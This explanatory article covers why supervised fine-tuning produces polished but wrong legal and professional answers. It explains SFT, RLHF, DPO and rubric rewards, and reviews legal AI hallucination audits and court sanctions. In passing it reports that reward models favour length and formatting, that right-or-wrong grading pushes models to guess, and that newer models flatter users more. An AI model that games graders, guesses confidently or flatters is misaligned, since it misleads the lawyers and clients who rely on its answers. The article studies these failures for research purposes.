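# Why supervised fine-tuning falls short of professional-quality output, and what feedback training adds

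## Supervised fine-tuning, feedback training and two kinds of quality

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of training in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to imitate example answers. SFT turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. It can also give those answers the form and tone of a lawyer's memo or a doctor's note, but their content can still be wrong. Most developers follow SFT with feedback training, in which the model learns from judgements of which of two answers is better, how many points an answer earns, or whether it passes a check.

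### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. Training begins with predicting the next token in trillions of tokens of web text, books and code. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of language and fact, but it only continues text. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 1* of a course on the later training stages. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a model that had gone through the later stages, gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped.

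*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying problem an objective mismatch. Pretraining captures the statistics of language, but a user wants a particular task done, and for many tasks nobody can write the goal as a formula. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the need for a formula by training the model to imitate examples. Trainers can show it good summaries, for instance, without defining what makes a summary good.

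The examples are called demonstrations, and a person or another model writes them. For one demonstration, SFT minimises this quantity, the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(d_t \mid x,\, d_{<t})$$

- $x$ is the prompt and $d$ is the demonstration, which is $n$ tokens long.
- $d_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $d_{<t}$ stands for all the answer's tokens before it.
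- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $p_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to that token at that point.

A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. A token at probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adds up the loss over all the demonstrations and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total, so the model gradually gives the demonstrations higher probability. The sum weights every token equally, whether it is a comma or the number that determines the conclusion of a legal opinion. Yang points out this limitation in *Lecture 7* of a Stanford course on language processing.

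### Learning from judgements

Feedback training most often uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked by a person or another language model. Trainers like these pairs because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also prefer on-policy pairs, in which both answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own habits and mistakes. However, the marked answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

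To get from pairs to scores, trainers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ on prompt $x$. The function $r$ gives each answer a score, or reward. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so only that difference affects the result. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores two points higher wins about 88 per cent of the time.

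Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores in two steps. Trainers first fit a reward model, a network that learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to its SFT starting point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, which made this sequence standard for several years.

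Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective, reward minus penalty, and worked out what the ideal model would look like. For that model, the reward of an answer $y$ equals $\beta\, g(y)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here $g(y)$ is the answer's gain, meaning how far training has raised the logarithm of its probability above the starting value, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The awkward part is the prompt term, which is expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that trainers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

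$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)$$

- $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$.
- $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. The reference is normally the model as SFT left it.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.

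At the start the two models are identical, both gains are zero, and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. The loss falls as the winner's gain rises relative to the loser's. Because it depends only on the gap between the two gains, it can fall even while the winning answer becomes less probable, provided the losing answer's probability drops faster. SFT has no counterpart to the losing answer, so its loss contains nothing about what to avoid.

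Judgements can also take the form of points. A rubric, in the definition of Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, is a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a grader can check independently. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a reward for reinforcement learning:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

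The value $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. A language model usually grades the answer. An automatic check is the special case with a single criterion, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Such checks are common in mathematics and coding but rare for open legal or medical questions, which is why there is interest in rubrics for professional work.

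In practice, the order of the stages varies more than in the textbook version. Lambert describes training Tülu 3 with SFT on about a million examples, then on about a million on-policy preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT on more than 100,000 worked solutions, then a long run of reinforcement learning, then SFT on about 800,000 examples, then more reinforcement learning. Several 2026 models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, begin with general SFT. Developers then train specialist models for separate fields with more SFT and reinforcement learning, and use all the specialists to teach one final model.

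R1's second round of SFT has features of both categories. The trainers drew its examples from the model's own output by rejection sampling, which means generating many answers, scoring them and keeping the best. They trained the model with the SFT loss, but used the scores to choose which answers it would copy. It makes sense to count this as feedback training, because the information about quality comes from the scoring.

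### Surface quality and expert correctness

All of these methods push a model towards "better" answers, which in professional work means both surface quality and expert correctness. Surface quality is the fluency, structure, tone and professional form that a reader can see without checking the substance. Expert correctness means that a qualified practitioner who checked the answer would find it sound, complete and supported by its sources. Surface quality has value, since a muddled memo wastes a client's money. Problems arise when readers treat it as evidence of correctness, or when a training signal rewards it as if it were. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models built from preferences tend to favour superficial features such as length and formatting.

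Expert correctness has several parts. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 realistic questions, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria. The test for legal accuracy is "Is the statement of the law applicable, correct, and complete?" Applying that law to the client's facts is a separate category, because an answer can state the right rule and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

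A legal rule also has to come from the right jurisdiction and period. Courts overrule precedents, legislatures amend statutes, and neighbouring jurisdictions disagree. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) adds that even a passage from the correct court and period may not apply if some special condition is not met. A text can therefore look relevant but be useless, and a model trained on text is good at capturing resemblance.

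Magesh and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is true from whether it is grounded, meaning that the authorities it relies on support it. In their example, the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is true. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is misgrounded, because the case is real but irrelevant to the statement. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss this error. Magesh and colleagues count misgrounded answers as hallucinations, alongside false ones.

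Material exceptions matter too, since a general rule without the exception that covers the client is bad advice. Studies score omissions differently. Magesh and colleagues code a partly complete answer as correct if nothing in it is false, whereas an answer can lose points under a PRBench rubric for what it leaves out. The rate of "correct" answers may therefore reflect a more lenient standard in one study than in another.

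The last part is abstention, which means declining to answer when the evidence or the model's knowledge falls short. PRBench gives credit for stating assumptions, asking about missing facts and explaining how the law would apply to different versions of those facts. But a tool that refused every question would be useless, even though it would never state a falsehood, so Magesh and colleagues classify refusals separately, as incomplete answers.

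These parts can vary independently. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on a legal model from the publisher Thomson Reuters, human raters separately scored soundness, completeness, relevance, clarity and usefulness. The competing models scored close together on soundness but further apart on completeness. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a paper on training models to answer open-ended medical questions, gives a similar list of what feedback has to capture: factuality, completeness, safety and appropriate uncertainty.

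### An invented example

The following case, including its law, is invented. A client in the state of Norland bought a printing press under a written contract, and the supplier delivered it in a defective condition on 4 March 2021. It is now June 2024. The client's lawyer wants to know how long the client has to sue. Section 12 of Norland's Limitation Act allows six years for claims on written contracts. Another section allows two years for personal injury. One model replies:

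> A buyer must sue for breach of a written contract within six years of the breach (Limitation Act, section 12). Here the breach occurred on delivery, 4 March 2021, so the period ends on 4 March 2027. If the supplier deliberately concealed the defect, the six years start only on the day the buyer discovered it. Could you please check the delivery date against the signed delivery note?

Another model replies:

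A buyer must sue for breach of a written contract within two years of the breach (Limitation Act, section 12). Here the breach occurred on delivery, 4 March 2021, so the period ends on 4 March 2023. If the supplier deliberately concealed the defect, the two years start only on the day the buyer discovered it. Could you check the delivery date against the signed delivery note?

The answers differ in two of their 64 words. Their surface quality is identical, and both give sensible advice about the delivery note. The two-year answer names the right jurisdiction's statute, cites a real section and mentions the exception for concealment. It is still worthless, because a lawyer who trusted it would tell the client that the claim had expired fifteen months earlier, when it had more than two and a half years left.

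If the six-year answer serves as a demonstration, the word "six" contributes one of several dozen terms in the SFT loss. If the two answers form a preference pair, everything before "six" and "two" is the same in both and cancels out of the DPO loss, so the whole training signal comes from the point where they differ. This is an advantage only if the judge knows the statute. A judge who does not know it has to guess, and a wrong guess trains the model just as efficiently to answer "two".

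A rubric carries the same risk. It might give 10 points for the six-year period, 5 for counting from delivery, 4 for the concealment exception and 1 for plain language. The correct answer would then score 1.0 and the wrong one 0.5. If the rubric covered only structure, tone and clarity, both answers would get full marks.

The claim under test has two parts. The first is that a model trained with SFT alone can learn to write like an expert and still make errors an expert would not. The second is that feedback training reduces these errors, so a practitioner checking the model's answers would find more of them correct.

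## Audits of legal AI: how often fluent answers are wrong

Law is a convenient field for testing whether polished answers are also correct. Anyone with a law library can check whether a cited case exists, and a lawyer can read the case to see whether it supports the point. Researchers have run these checks on chatbots and commercial research tools, and judges have had to run them on documents that lawyers and litigants filed in court.

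### Chatbots asked about real cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They put 14 kinds of question about these cases to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, in more than 800,000 queries. Some questions were easy, such as which court decided the case or who wrote the opinion, while others required legal understanding, such as what the court had held. The models had no database to consult.

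For nine of the tasks, the researchers checked the answers against existing court records. No such records cover the holding or the factual background of every case, so for the other five tasks they asked each question twice, with some randomness in the output, and used GPT-4 to flag pairs of answers that contradicted each other. At least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong, but a model can also make the same mistake twice, so this method gives only a lower bound on the error rate.

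On the nine tasks with known answers, GPT-4 was wrong 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 88 per cent, with the other two models in between. On questions about a case's central holding, the lower bound on the error rate was 63 per cent. The models did about as well as random guessing when asked whether one Supreme Court decision agreed with another.

The models made fewer errors on famous cases. Error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts, and for three of the four models they also fell sharply among the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had read a great deal about landmark cases and very little about the rest. But an answer about an obscure ruling can take the same form as an answer about a landmark, so the reader can't tell from the text that it is more likely to be wrong.

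The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Dahl and colleagues extracted a confidence score for each answer and compared the scores with how often the answers were right. All four models were overconfident, PaLM 2 by about 6 percentage points on average, GPT-4 by 19 and Llama 2 by 42. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did. A model with reliable confidence scores could in principle be trained to abstain when its confidence is low.

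Some of the questions had false premises. The researchers asked for the dissenting opinion of a judge who had not dissented, or for the year a court overruled a case that had never been overruled. The models often supplied an opinion or a year anyway. Llama 2 seldom did, but mainly because it tended to deny that the case or the judge existed, which was also wrong.

These models date from 2023, and few lawyers would ask a chatbot to recite the details of an obscure opinion from memory. The 58 per cent is therefore best read as a measure of how much case law GPT-4 had failed to memorise, rather than how often a memo drafted with it would mislead a client.

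### Commercial research tools

Legal publishers tried to solve the memory problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a database for relevant documents and gives their text to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on this basis. Several of the same researchers tested this claim in the Stanford audit, *Hallucination-Free?*, whose definitions of grounded and misgrounded answers appear above.

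Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 were about disagreements between courts, overturned cases or recent changes. Another 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers ran the questions on three commercial tools, and on GPT-4 without a database, between March and May 2024.

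They graded every answer by hand. As a check, another grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85 per cent. The results for the commercial tools were as follows.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
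| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without a supporting source. The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's is low largely because it often didn't give a full answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall, but direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI) were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

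A company promised hallucination-free citations with a tool that hallucinated on one question in six in the Stanford audit. Whether the promise holds depends largely on how "hallucination" is defined. If it means only an invented source, a link to any real document passes, but the audit also counted misgrounded and false answers. For example, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, with a working citation to a real 2010 decision that was not notable and was written by another judge.

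Many of the errors were of this kind. One Westlaw answer cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. Another stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as good law and supported this by citing the case that had overruled it. A lawyer would have to read the cited cases to discover the problem.

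Even specialists conflate invented and misused sources. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on checking legal citations automatically, describes the Stanford result as "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". That overstates how often the tools invented sources and obscures the errors that are harder to catch.

Some of these failures began in the search and others in how the model used the results. The researchers inferred the likely causes by comparing each answer with the retrieved documents, and many answers had more than one cause. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of hallucinated answers and faulty reasoning to 28 per cent. For Westlaw, the figures were 20 and 61 per cent. In one case, the retrieved passage described the defendant's position on property rights in the online game Second Life, but the answer attributed that position to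 the court.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more statements, and a single false one made the whole answer count as hallucinated, so part of Westlaw's higher rate may reflect length. This is still a concern, because a longer answer looks more thorough and takes longer to check.

The researchers tested whether retrieval had solved the problem, and in spring 2024 it had not. They deliberately chose hard questions and do not present 17 or 33 per cent as the error rate of everyday use.

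### Newer models and tools

Invented citations have since become much rarer, though not steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They modelled the tasks on filings in which courts had found invented material, and checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 per cent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a statistically significant increase.

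These rates are per citation, so they are not comparable with the Stanford rates, which are per answer. If errors are independent, a rate of 6.57 per cent gives a brief with ten citations about an even chance of containing at least one bad one. At 1.23 per cent, the chance is about 12 per cent. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true figures somewhat lower. But newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which are harder to verify.

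The test also defined failure narrowly, counting a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. A real case cited for a point it does not support would pass. The 1.23 per cent is therefore a minimum, because it leaves out the type of error that was common in the Stanford examples.

Those subtler errors are also hard for machines to catch. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added examples of holdings that language models had misstated, and asked AI systems to find the bad citations. Their best system, GPT-5 with access to search tools, caught 84 per cent overall but only 53 per cent of wrong page references, and it raised many false alarms. It also found several genuine citation errors in briefs that lawyers had written before chatbots existed.

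The audits described so far don't compare AI with humans. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 benchmark from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. To count as accurate, an answer had to be substantively correct, with no incorrect elements. According to the figures on Xira, the lawyers averaged 71 per cent for accuracy, while ChatGPT scored 80 per cent and the specialist tools 79 to 81.

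So on this test the AI systems were wrong less often than the lawyers. This complicates the claim that a fine-tuned model makes errors an expert would not. However, the test compared AI with average lawyers under test conditions, not with experts who had checked the point, and total scores don't show whether the two groups made the same mistakes. A lawyer may miss an exception but would be unlikely to say that the Nebraska Supreme Court had overruled Washington. Still, an AI error rate is weak evidence that AI falls below professional standard unless there is a human error rate to compare it with.

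The *VLAIR* sample is also incomplete. The big legal publishers are absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then declined to have its results published. Vendors with poor scores have the most reason to withdraw, so the published average may overstate the market's performance. The rise from 65 per cent for the best tool in the Stanford audit to about 80 per cent in *VLAIR* does not measure progress, because the questions, grading and products all differ.

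The evidence on the newest models is thinner and less specific to law. Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* reports a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. The latest models hardly ever cited works that do not exist, but they agreed with the user more than earlier models did. For legal work that would be both good and bad, since a client's or lawyer's question often contains a mistake.

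### Invented cases in court

The best-known legal hallucinations came to light through litigation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a response to the airline's request that a federal court dismiss a personal injury claim. The response cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The invented decisions had plausible names, quotations and citations to further cases.

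When the airline's lawyers and the court could not find the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalised them mainly for their conduct after the challenge, finding that they had acted in bad faith.

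UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it the first high-profile instance of a lawyer relying on hallucinated authority. An appeal court in Western Australia had already noted fictitious authorities in a self-represented man's case that May, and suspected that ChatGPT or a similar tool had produced them.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. His list had 206 cases that July (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

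Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases where a decision by a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation alone does not qualify, although the list includes some cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI. It omits false citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer caught before filing, or that a judge did not mention, as well as advice that never reached a court. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get. Other trackers use different criteria. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British cases by including suspected ones.

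The list also overrepresents the crudest errors. Opposing lawyers can find out in a minute or two that a case does not exist, but a misdescribed holding may go unnoticed. The list includes misrepresented cases only when a court has noticed and mentioned them.

Most of the US entries come from people representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 885 of these in October 2026, and 587 involving lawyers. For 466 of the 587, the record does not name the AI tool. Among the rest, ChatGPT is the most common, but perhaps 30 to 40 entries involve products sold to lawyers. In *Farris*, one of these cases, a lawyer admitted to a federal appeals court in 2026 that the tool was CoCounsel, from Thomson Reuters.

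Nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI, so 2,334 cases could mean a high error rate among a few users or a tiny one among millions. Charlotin himself told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Scientific papers can be counted, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) could search 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for works that do not exist.

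The quarterly counts are a little more informative than the total. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, which fits the drop in invented citations since GPT-3.5. If more people are using AI every quarter, the rate per filing must be falling faster than the count. But users may also have learned to check their citations, and the counts for recent quarters could still rise as more decisions are found. Invented citations also rose slightly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which is a reason not to treat the improvement as settled.

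A legal argument can be right even if a citation supporting it is invented. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations "because they were right on the merits" (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). The *Luther v. Locke* answer had the opposite problem, because it attached a real citation to a false statement.

### From errors to causes

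It is fairly safe to conclude that legal text can have the right form and the wrong content, and that this happens often enough to matter. The evidence is less direct than it looks, because none of these researchers graded style separately from substance, and a lawyer who files a document without reading it has not judged how well it is written. The answers themselves are better evidence, since they have citations in the proper form, confident summaries of holdings and correct legal vocabulary.

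The audits don't establish that supervised fine-tuning caused these errors. ChatGPT and the chat version of Llama 2 had been through RLHF as well as SFT, and Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, which was also trained with RLHF, so the errors remained after feedback training. The results are consistent with several explanations. SFT may have taught the models to answer confidently, and feedback training may have failed to remove that habit or made it worse by rewarding answers that pleased the judges. The base model may also never have learned the obscure cases.

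The ChatGPT series does not settle the question either. Every generation had feedback training, yet the share of hallucinated citations fell from about 25 per cent to 1 per cent, then rose to nearly 7 per cent. The presence of a feedback stage cannot by itself explain that variation. OpenAI changed the models' size, their data and the details of both training stages between generations, so the series cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

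Commercial tools also depend on a search engine, and if it returns the wrong statute, training on answers can help only by teaching the model to abstain. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took search out of the test by fixing what the model reads. They used 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. In some versions the model received the passage containing the answer along with nine irrelevant ones, and in others it received ten irrelevant passages and should have declined to answer. A wrong answer in either version is therefore the model's own failure. Separating the effects of SFT and feedback training requires the same kind of control, with one base model trained with and without the feedback stage and both versions tested on the same questions with the same documents.

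## Theoretical arguments about what imitation can teach

Nobody can tell from the audits which stage of training produced the errors, but the training methods give some reason to suspect imitation. Chaudhari and colleagues call SFT a behaviourist approach because it reproduces answers that people like without modelling what those people wanted. RLHF is meant to infer the aim behind their judgements. It relies on the assumptions that a numerical score can express that aim and that a neural network can learn to give that score.

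Five arguments link imitation to answers that are well written but wrong. Each has a serious counterargument. The arguments that errors accumulate and that a model can't surpass its demonstrator's skill are weaker than they first look.

### A loss spread over every token

Take a shortened version of the Norland answer, 60 tokens long, in which the limitation period appears once. Suppose the model at first gives each of the 59 routine tokens a probability of 0.90. At the decisive position it gives the correct "six" 0.2 and the wrong "two" 0.6. Some SFT on the correct answer then raises the routine tokens to 0.95 and "six" to 0.5. The loss falls by:

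$$59\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 3.19 + 0.92 = 4.11$$

These figures are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Routine tokens account for 78 per cent of the improvement. A trainer who watched only the loss would see it drop from 7.8 to 3.7, but a model that picks words in proportion to these probabilities would still get the period wrong half the time.

The loss also penalises harmless variety. If "must sue" and "must bring a claim" are equally good and the model splits its probability evenly between them, its loss at that point is 0.69 nats, the same as if it had given the correct limitation period a probability of only 50%.

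Now suppose the trainers have a preference pair in which the answers differ only in the number. DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises "six" from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers "two" from 0.6 to 0.3. Assume that training changes the probabilities of the words after the number equally in both answers, so that they cancel, as the words before it do. The loss started at 0.693 and is now:

$$-\ln \sigma\Big(0.1\,\Big[\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}\Big]\Big) = -\ln\sigma(0.161) \approx 0.616$$

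The decisive token accounts for all of that fall, compared with 22 per cent for SFT. The fall is small, but its size matters less than the decisive token's share of it, because the two losses are on different scales and trainers choose the step size for each separately.

SFT does push hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A token with probability $p$ gets a push of $1-p$ on its raw score, the number that the model converts into a probability. The push is 0.8 for "six" at probability 0.2 and 0.1 for a routine token at 0.9, so SFT corrects the bad guess eight times as strongly as it adjusts any one routine token.

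Over a whole dataset, this advantage shrinks. In a set of 10,000 demonstrations of legal advice, nearly all would state a rule, put a citation in brackets and then apply the rule to the client, so the pushes towards that form add up thousands of times. The Norland limitation period may appear in only one demonstration. The model will learn the form early but need many more passes over the data to learn the fact.

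The DPO calculation also makes feedback training look more effective than it is. Two answers that a model writes freely will differ in length, order and tone, so the training signal spreads over all those differences. Trainers get the full benefit only when the two answers differ just in what they want the model to improve.

### Facts the model does not know

With enough passes over the data, SFT will fit the facts too, because little loss remains on the routine tokens. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the danger of this in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. A lawyer who writes a demonstration about Norland looks up section 12 and writes "six years". If the base model has already learned the Act from its training text, the demonstration teaches it to report what it has learned. If not, the model can lower its loss only by becoming more likely to state a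 specific number confidently without the knowledge to support it. It may then do the same when a user asks about another country.

The lawyer can also make the opposite mistake by writing "I'm not sure" about something the model does know, which teaches it to withhold an answer. The lawyer can't avoid both mistakes without knowing what the model knows. Models know different things, so demonstrations that suit one will be wrong for another.

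Schulman's remedy was to let the model answer and to score the result so that a guess pays only when it is likely to be right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4 and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect:

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-4) = 5p - 4$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. At 60 per cent confidence, an answer loses a point on average, so the model should abstain. At 90 per cent, an answer gains half a point on average. If wrong answers carried no penalty, even a guess made with 5 per cent confidence would score better on average than abstaining.

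Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$. A threshold of 50 per cent therefore needs a penalty of 1, 75 per cent a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 90 per cent a penalty of 9. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions. A lawyer could then ask for a best guess when brainstorming and for near certainty about a filing deadline.

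Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech also trace false statements to pretraining, before SFT. They compare writing with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this task by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that a base model's error rate in writing is at least about twice the rate at which this test misclassifies statements. The bound has two correction terms. The first is small when plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and the second is small when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, which ordinary pretraining encourages.

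Their standard example is birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names with dates. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Limitation periods in minor jurisdictions are somewhat like birthdays, since the grammar of a statute doesn't indicate whether the period is six years or two.

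The proof covers only base models. A system that looks up answers in a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Later training could therefore remove the errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame its failure to do so on how developers test models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, uses a rubric under which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

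This weakens the case for feedback training in itself. Training with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones teaches guessing too, so any improvement in abstention has to come from the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues do credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

The penalty's effectiveness also depends on how well the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. GPT-4, for example, was overconfident by 19 percentage points on the questions about court cases. If the same gap applied at a confidence of 85 per cent, its actual accuracy would be 66 per cent, and each answer would lose 0.7 points on average. Training can correct for this by making answers that keep losing points less probable, but only on the kinds of question that the trainers include. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI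 chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

There are two good replies to Schulman. The first is that the prompt can include the facts. If the demonstration comes with the text of section 12, the model can learn to read the period from it and doesn't need to have memorised it. Legal research tools are meant to work this way, but this depends on the search finding the right section.

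The other reply is that trainers can find out which questions the model can answer. They can ask it each question several times and write demonstrations of abstaining for the ones it keeps getting wrong. This uses the ordinary SFT loss, but somebody has to mark the model's own answers, so it counts as feedback training for the same reason R1's rejection sampling does. It supports Schulman's point that the information has to come from the model's own attempts.

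The next section describes experiments that test his prediction directly by fine-tuning models on unfamiliar facts. A similar mismatch can occur with skills. In *Beyond Templates*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used plain SFT to train three models on 5,383 long solutions that a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, had written for mathematics problems. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks fell for all three.

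| Size of the small model | Before | After plain SFT | After SFT on adapted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 27.9% | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 44.4% | 33.7% | 44.6% |
| 3 billion | 50.4% | 43.7% | 51.5% |

For the last column, Wu and colleagues had the small model try to finish the expert's solution from each step. Where its success rate dropped sharply, they cut the solution short, let the small model continue alone, and kept the result only if it reached the right answer. This avoided the damage but raised scores by at most about one point. On a smaller set of 817 carefully chosen solutions, plain SFT did much less harm, lowering scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The small models had already been through instruction training, so some of the loss may come from disturbing that training rather than from solutions that were too hard.

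### Errors that build on one another

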